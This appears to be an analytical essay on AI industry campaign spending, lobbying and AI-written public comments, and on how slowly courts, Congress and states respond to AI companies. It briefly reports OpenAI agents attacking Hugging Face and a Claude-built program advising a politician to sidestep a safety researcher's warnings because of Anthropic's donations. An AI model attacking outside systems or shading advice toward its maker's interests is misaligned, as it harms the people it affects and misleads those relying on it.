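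People who dislike AI may still vote on other issues. HR NEWS notes that polls did not show AI ranking high among the issues that decide people's votes. Voters were also angry about prices and the war in Iran, and the president's party usually loses seats in midterms.

Republicans backed by other donors also lost. The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that Elon Musk spent more than $445 million, over seven times what the two AI networks together reported to the FEC for federal races. About $205 million of that went to a losing Senate race in Texas. The crypto industry spent $166 million, including $64 million against Sherrod Brown, who won in Ohio. Graham might therefore have lost even without the AI industry's involvement.

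One way to test whether AI money hurt Republican candidates would be to compare those who received it with similar Republicans who didn't, allowing for how their districts had voted before. If the money hurt them, the recipients should have lost more support. A survey experiment could test this more precisely by showing everyone the same advertisement and telling a random half who had paid for it.

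### Races that few people follow

The Leading the Future network spent $27.4 million on primaries, according to UA.News. It thought its money had more effect in primaries because the candidates are less well known and still working out their views on AI.

In a general election, most voters choose the party they usually support, and advertisements rarely change that. But Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's 2018 review of field experiments found effects in primaries and ballot measures, where party labels can't guide voters.

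California's Proposition 40 fits this pattern. It would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth, and its opponents outspent its supporters by about 250 to 1. On election night it seemed likely to fail, although some voters would have opposed it regardless of the spending.

The primary ads often didn't mention AI. In Illinois, ads from AI and crypto committees were mostly about fighting Trump and supporting liberal policies, Fortune (2026) reported. Voters who didn't know about the funding couldn't hold it against the candidate. In Texas, the network spent $1.4 million on four Republicans, all of whom won or reached a runoff, according to Fox News.

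Some spending also clearly failed. Think Big spent $1.4 million on Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois, and he lost. Juliana Stratton won the state's Senate primary even though crypto donors spent more than $10 million against her.

The effect of campaign money is easy to overestimate because donors prefer likely winners. The economist Steven Levitt tried to avoid this problem in 1994 by studying House elections in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. The candidates' personal qualities stayed much the same, so he could see whether changes in spending went with changes in votes. He estimated that an extra $100,000 in 1990 prices won less than a third of a percentage point of the vote. However, he studied general elections. A comparable test for primaries would be to run advertisements in randomly chosen areas and compare the votes.

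### What a threat can do without spending

Even a perfect measure of votes would miss the influence a fund has by frightening legislators. Suppose a fund has $30 million and needs $10 million to defeat one legislator, so it can punish only three. If one legislator defies it, she can expect it to spend the full $10 million against her. If 60 defy it together, each has a one in 20 chance of becoming a target. The fund may never have to spend anything, because each legislator has a reason to wait for the others, much like citizens who won't protest alone.

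Leading the Future still had $34 million across its network in October. After the election, its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Opponents so need only 41 of the 100 senators to block a bill. If legislators are too nervous to introduce a bill at all, there is no vote to study. Bachrach and Baratz said Dahl had missed this kind of influence, which is called agenda control.

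The crypto industry is the precedent. Its super PAC, Fairshake, helped defeat Brown in 2024. In 2025 Congress passed a digital currency law that the industry wanted, with votes from both parties. Fear of Fairshake may have helped it pass, but Trump also supported the law, and some legislators probably thought it was a good one. Brown's victory in 2026 should make the threat less frightening. If Democrats now become more willing to oppose crypto companies, that would suggest fear had influenced them before.

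For AI, one could compare retiring legislators with similar colleagues seeking reelection. If the threat works, the retiring legislators should support regulation more often, and the gap should have widened after Bores lost. But legislators seeking reelection may also fear voters who dislike AI, which would push them towards regulation. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, predicted in a syndicated story carried by NDTV Profit that they would fear those voters more than AI money.

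Money can also buy access to politicians. In a 2016 study, Kalla and Broockman worked with a campaign group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. The group told a random selection of offices that the people attending were local donors, and told the rest that they were local constituents. Offices that were told to expect donors arranged a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff 12.5% of the time, compared with 2.4% for offices that were told to expect constituents. The study didn't test whether the meetings changed any votes.

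The evidence that contributions change votes is weaker. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies in 2003 and found no significant effect on legislators' votes in roughly three quarters of the estimates. Donors can also misjudge the people they help. Donalds endorsed state AI regulation after accepting Leading the Future's support, and Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who received $1.1 million in help, called for federal guardrails.

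On the evidence so far, AI money had little success in competitive general elections but may have influenced some primaries. Its effect on legislators is still unknown. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, which favours stricter campaign-finance rules, told Scripps News that the spending would bring results once the new Congress took office. Testing that prediction will require evidence from 2027 and later.

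### Lobbying

Companies can also lobby legislators and officials between elections. OpenAI's reported spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to about $3 million in 2025, when Anthropic spent a similar amount. Meta spent more than $26 million in 2025, though that covered all its interests, not just AI. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic had both doubled their spending in 2026, their combined total would have been about $12 million, a third of what Leading the Future's committees spent on federal races.

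Even a small lobbying budget can buy a lot of influence. Few congressional offices employ anyone who understands how companies train models, so a lobbyist who offers a clear explanation and a draft amendment saves them weeks of work. The political scientists Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff called this kind of assistance a legislative subsidy, because it mostly helps legislators do more of what they already wanted. It can influence a law without changing anyone's mind. Disclosure reports list the cost of lobbying and the subjects discussed, but seldom show who supplied a particular sentence in a bill.

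Leading the Future's nonprofit, Build American AI, tries to influence officials through the public, with issue campaigns and what it presents as grassroots organising against stricter regulation. Anyone running such a campaign can now also use AI to write letters.

### Letters to public bodies

Public agencies often have to invite comments before they make a rule. In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air-quality agency voted 7 to 5 against rules meant to reduce sales of gas furnaces and water heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 opposing comments. The Los Angeles Times later reported that a consultant had organised the comments through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered campaigning. When the agency contacted a small sample of the supposed authors, at least three said they hadn't written the comments.

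Three denials are too few to show how many of the 20,000 comments were false, and real people may have approved letters that software drafted. The comments may not have decided the vote, since board members had heard objections about cost from many others. The dispute was over gas appliances, so the case shows what AI can do for any organised interest rather than how AI companies spent their own money.

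People were submitting fake comments to government consultations before chatbots existed. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments in a 2017 federal consultation on internet regulation were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign that produced 8.5 million of them, and a college student who held the opposite view had submitted 7.7 million. Many of the fake comments used repeated text, which made them easier to detect, but AI can word each comment differently. In 2019 a Harvard student, Max Weiss, used an early language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, more than half of all those submitted. Volunteers did no better than guessing when they tried to tell them from human comments. Weiss then told the government what he had done.

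Legislators also struggle to tell AI-written emails from human ones. The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent more than 7,000 state legislators emails about several issues. Students wrote some of the emails and GPT-3 wrote the others. The reply rate for the AI-written emails was less than two percentage points lower. A reply takes an assistant a few minutes and commits the legislator to nothing, so the experiment measured whether the emails seemed genuine, not whether they changed policy.

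Agencies can protect themselves by checking the identities of a random sample of commenters, as the California agency began to do, and by judging comments on their arguments instead of their number. But checking identities takes money and may discourage people who fear retaliation. Ignoring the number takes away one of the few ways residents without technical expertise could show how many of them cared.

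## Do governments, courts and the public respond in time?

The AI industry can use money and letter campaigns to help win a vote, but legislators can later repeal the law, courts can strike it down, and voters can remove whoever passed it. In Brazil, Uganda and Peru, corrections like these took years, which may be too slow for AI.

### How long recent responses took

| Case | Event | Disclosure | First official response | Binding effect | Time taken |
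|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's search monopoly | Default-search deal with Apple, from 2005 | Broadly known for years | Federal investigation, 2011; lawsuit, 20 October 2020 | Final order, December 2025 | Over 5 years from lawsuit to order |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk uses | No single event | – | Proposal, 21 April 2021 | Originally due 2 August 2026, now 2 December 2027 | Over 6½ years from the proposal |
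| California's law on frontier developers | No single event | – | First bill, February 2024 | In force 1 January 2026 | Almost 2 years |
| New York's RAISE Act | No single event | – | Bill, March 2025 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | 22 months |
| Proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws | House committee draft, 11 May 2025 | Same day | State attorneys general object, 16 May | Senate removes it, 1 July 2025 | 51 days |
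| Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic | 3 March 2026 | March 2026 | Lawsuits in two courts | Final rulings, 27 August and 25 September 2026 | Almost 6 months to the first ruling |
| Attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents | 11–13 July 2026 | 16 July | Senate investigation, early September | No new federal law by early December | – |

AI changed a great deal over these intervals. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that GPT-4, released in March 2023, could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person 3.5 minutes, and that GPT-5, released in August 2025, could complete half of those that take 214 minutes. METR later lowered its recent figures by up to a fifth, which makes the increase roughly 50- to 60-fold in 29 months. Britain's AI Security Institute has since estimated that a stricter version of this measure doubles about every four months. At that rate, task length would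 almost triple in the time Anthropic waited for its first final ruling, and would grow about 45-fold between the introduction of New York's bill and the law taking effect.

These multiples exaggerate how quickly laws go out of date. A company whose model can do tasks 45 times as long doesn't have 45 times the influence, and a duty to report accidents applies to whichever model causes one. But rules with fixed numbers do go out of date. For example, the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would cover only developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If the computing needed to train a given model keeps falling at its recent rate, a developer could match such a model two years later with far less computing and not be covered. The leading developers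 would probably still be covered because they keep using more computing.

The Hugging Face case shows that exposure can be fast. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed the attack three days after it ended. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). But Hugging Face was the victim and had good reason to disclose the attack. If an AI system misbehaves only on its maker's computers, there may be no outsider to report it.

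### Google kept its business while the courts worked

The Justice Department sued Google a few months after OpenAI released GPT-3. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, partly by paying to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. By then ChatGPT was almost two years old. In September 2025 Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and he gave weight to the new competition from AI.

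Judge Mehta's final order required Google to share data and search results with rivals. On 30 October he complained about how long it was taking to get these remedies ready (Koenig, 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*). Both sides appealed, and the appeals court will hear the case in January, more than six years after the suit began (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*). The government wants the court to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, 2026, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*).

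The remedy may still help companies that barely existed when the case started. Koenig's *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* (2026) reports that a technical committee overseeing the remedy told Mehta in November that Google could share search results with generative AI companies while preventing "grounding", the use of those results to support a chatbot's answers. But an AI company would probably want the results for grounding.

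A second case, about the software that sells advertising space on websites, began in January 2023 and reached a remedy in September 2026. Judge Leonie Brinkema also refused to break up Google. Digiday's *Why Google's ad business escaped a breakup* reports that she worried during the trial that nobody could say what the market would look like in three to five years. Google would also have appealed against a forced sale, probably delaying it for years, while rules on its conduct could take effect within a year.

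Her order has some force. It stops Google from making publishers use two of its products together, and a monitor with access to Google's source code will check compliance for six years. National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case* cites a government expert's estimate that ending just one pricing rule would cut Google's fee from 20% to about 16.6%, or by about $3.40 on every $100 of advertising. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, thinks the two remedies are far too mild for the violations. He works for the Open Markets Institute, which supported the government in both cases.

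The delay favoured Google because it could keep earning money from its products until a judge ordered otherwise. Delay works against a company in disputes where it must get permission before it acts.

### New laws and attempts to override them

The European Union took 39 months to bring its proposed AI Act into force, and about eight months to postpone part of it. High-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were to face new duties from 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the law postponing those duties came on 27 July, six days before they were due to start. Changing a date is much easier than writing a law, and the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. But the delay gave companies at least another 16 months without these duties.

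American states have been faster. California's governor vetoed a bill on frontier models in September 2024 and signed a milder one a year later. The 2025 law requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. The fine for a violation can reach $1 million, about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its August 2026 rate. New York has a law with similar aims. Both laws give the public information but do little to limit what the companies may build.

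The companies' main response to state laws is to seek pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides them. The Senate defeated the strongest version 99 to 1 in July 2025, but Republicans were trying again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Trump issued an order against state laws in December, and in March 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard". A bipartisan House draft in June would have blocked state laws for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*).

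Even an unsuccessful challenge to state AI laws may discourage states from regulating AI. Colorado weakened its 2024 AI law in May, before any court had ruled on suits from xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The suits may have contributed, but Governor Jared Polis already had doubts about the law when he signed it. Connecticut's governor, however, signed a broad AI law this year after a technology trade group asked him to veto it.

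That group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, has a reasonable argument for one national rulebook. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports an example from the group's chief executive of laws that make companies verify users' ages but restrict the personal data they could use to do so. Small companies would find such conflicts hardest to handle. But a national law that replaces state laws leaves fewer places where people can get a rule changed. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, opposed the three-year block because "three years is a lifetime in AI". If task length doubles every four months, it would grow 512-fold over three years.

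Supporters of state laws now have the advantage. On 19 November Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, published a plan to replace the act's pre-emption clause with a federal minimum, which would let states keep laws that protect people more. Three days later the National Governors Association asked Congress to leave states in charge of AI use in areas they already regulate, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

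### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department. They later disagreed over how the military could use Claude. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted assurances that Claude would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. In February 2026 the company refused to drop its limits.

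On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. This allowed the department to exclude Claude from its contracts and its contractors' work. Anthropic challenged each decision in a different court.

A federal court in California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. It found that Hegseth had misused the first law, which concerns sabotage by an adversary, and had unconstitutionally punished the company for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). But on 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the exclusion under the second law by two votes to one.

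The second law covers risks from "any person", and the majority decided a supplier could be a risk without hostile intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two pieces of evidence in the case. Researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude and got refusals, and Anthropic had told officials that its terms ruled out a possible military operation. The department feared that soldiers could die if a model stopped cooperating during a battle. The judges considered that fear reasonable and said courts should resolve doubts about the law in the government's favour when national security is at stake.

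The majority also accepted that Hegseth had skipped steps the law required before he excluded a supplier, but called the error harmless, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). It rejected the retaliation claim too, so two courts looking at the same events disagreed about why the government had acted.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major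 cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). But the court has refused to rehear another case that a panel decided for the executive, on fast-track deportations, Lotshaw reported on 2 December (*DC Circ. Won't Rehear Expedited Removal Case*, 2026). For now, Anthropic's victory in California stands and the other exclusion remains in force.

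One can see Anthropic as a company checking a state. If AI does work that soldiers and officials could once have refused to do, the company that makes it may be among the few who can still refuse. This does check surveillance, but uncomfortably, since nobody elected Anthropic and it could change its terms at any time. The check is also weak if a competitor will supply a similar model on the Pentagon's terms.

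The same events also look like a state subduing a company. An official excluded Anthropic, a domestic supplier, within weeks of a contract dispute. Agencies had traditionally associated the powers used with hostile or compromised suppliers, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. Other AI companies now know what they might lose by refusing the government. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business, though no court has assessed that figure. But it kept its limits, and in November it raised $81.3 billion in the largest share offering on record, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026).

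The courts checked both sides to some extent. The California judge protected a company's right to criticise the government, and the appeals court decided that a supplier can't impose limits and still insist on staying in the supply chain. But neither court decided whether the military should use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Congress could settle that by law. Without such a law, executives and officials largely decide it when they negotiate contracts, which gives citizens very little say whichever side wins.

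### Employees and neighbours

People without official power sometimes get quicker results. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they didn't sign agreements not to criticise the company. Six days later OpenAI released most of them from the agreements. In June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies for a right to warn the public about risks. California's law on frontier developers protects some employees who report dangers, but it did not take effect until 19 months after the letter.

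OpenAI gave way quickly because it needed to recruit and keep talented staff. Companies can more easily ignore a resignation that doesn't affect their operations, and so can politicians. In September a researcher left Anthropic with a public warning about AI. *Democrats’ AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026) describes a program that an aide to Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, had built largely with Anthropic's Claude. After the resignation, the program advised Jeffries to pursue hearings "rather than a bill" and suggested that he avoid repeating the researcher's concerns because of Anthropic's donations to Democrats. Jeffries' office said he didn't know about the program and never used its material, so there is no evidence that it influenced him. The episode still resembles, on a small scale, Hadshar's invented scenario in which officials depend on AI advisers supplied by the company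 they oversee.

Neighbours of planned data centres have more leverage because developers usually need permission before they can build. In August 2025 Tucson's city council voted unanimously against a large data centre called Project Blue, about seven weeks after the county approved selling the land. Data Center Watch, a research project, estimated that local opposition blocked $18 billion of American data centre projects and delayed another $46 billion in the two years to March 2025. Slow procedures help residents in these disputes because delay costs the developer money.

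Local opposition is poorly suited to checking concentrated power, though. Most opponents worry about electricity prices, water or noise, and they may be satisfied if the developer builds elsewhere. Project Blue's developer continued outside the city with a design that uses less water. Fewer new data centres could even strengthen companies that already have plenty. Opposition may have a greater effect on national politics. In an NBC exit poll, 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. Voters tend to name many issues as important when a pollster lists them, so the poll doesn't show how many votes the issue changed.

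### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump signed an accord on AI with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. It relies mostly on voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). It also leaves room for later regulation. Trump has described his approach as encouraging "self-policing".

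Voluntary measures can start sooner than a law, and auditors may find problems that no legislator would. The risk is that the accord brings together parties who are supposed to check one another. An auditor chosen and paid by a company has a reason to be lenient, and a president who believes AI drives the stock market may have one for not examining the audits closely. If the auditor and the president are both satisfied, an outsider has little to enforce in court without a binding rule.

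Events at Nvidia in November support this worry. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a personal relationship that American officials saw as a security risk. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trump and Vice President JD Vance then pressed the company's directors to bring him back, which they did 11 days after he left. Trump's administration also decides which chips Nvidia may sell to China. After months of lobbying by Huang, it had agreed to let the company sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

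The same scandal shows that the merger is far from complete. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer suspected of smuggling chips, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case moved to the Justice Department in late 2025. After The New York Times published new revelations on 29 October 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist within 25 days. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before a Senate committee on 3 December. Newspapers and legislators from both parties had pushed the government to act against Nvidia's interests while the president was defending Huang.

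Anthropic's conduct is also evidence that the parties have not merged. Dario Amodei signed the accord four days after his company lost in the appeals court, and two weeks later Anthropic asked for a rehearing. A company can cooperate with the government on audits while fighting it over surveillance. It would be more worrying if companies started to drop such fights in return for lenient audits, and outsiders might find such a deal very hard to detect.

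### What the new Congress can do

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from 3 January 2027, and many of them want to regulate AI. Senator Bernie Sanders plans to revive a bill that would create a federal AI department, ban superintelligence and suspend work on advanced models until regulators set safety requirements, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Trahan's rewritten bill is much narrower and would expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

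The president can veto any of these bills. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Lau and colleagues put the Democrats at 259 or more in the House and 56 in the Senate, so they would need up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Some Republicans might agree to a narrow law. Senator Ted Cruz said he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

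Democrats also disagree about how to organise the work. Senator John Hickenlooper wants a special committee on AI because he thinks Congress has made too little progress since a Democratic working group began three years ago. But some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a similar panel in the House to protect their own authority. Such disputes can easily take several months.

Congress will probably investigate before it legislates, since the president can't veto a subpoena. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects lawmakers' promises to investigate AI companies, data centres and the industry's ties to the White House. A new bipartisan House caucus also plans to assess AI accidents as they happen. Hearings can quickly expose a company's conduct, but they can't by themselves stop it.

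### Whether a late check still works

Slow checks can still be powerful. The Justice Department sued the telephone monopoly AT&T in 1974, and the company broke up ten years later. Customers got a choice of long-distance companies, and AT&T never recovered its monopoly. Similarly, a future Congress could tax AI fortunes, break up a leading company or cancel powers that a president had taken. Leaders who expect this may restrain themselves in advance.

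A late decision works only if it undoes what someone gained in the meantime. Suppose an unlawful contract earns a company $5 billion a year and a lawsuit takes six years. A court that only bans the contract leaves the company with $30 billion to spend on its next advantage. State governments make this argument against Google. They write that unless the appeals court bans its payments to be the default, Google can "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (quoted in Dreid, 2026, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Fines and damages can recover some of the money, but they can't give rivals back the growth they missed.

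Delay can also weaken the legal case for a strong remedy. Judge Brinkema required a significant causal connection between Google's unlawful conduct and its monopoly before she would break up the company. The longer a company dominates a market, the more lawful reasons there are for its dominance, such as better products and loyal customers.

Some gains in power can't be reversed. A court can't recall a published model or bring back people killed by an autonomous weapon, and it can't easily restore elections once a ruler controls the army and the courts. AT&T couldn't replace the judge who oversaw its breakup, but a government with enough loyal AI systems might be able to ignore a ruling it dislikes.

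A legislature that expects to respond slowly can require permission in advance, as Tucson could for its data centre and as Sanders's bill would for advanced models. Companies, rather than the public, would then have to wait for regulators to act. But the officials who grant permission would gain considerable power over the companies, and Anthropic's experience with the Defense Department suggests that courts may be reluctant to restrain officials who cite national security.
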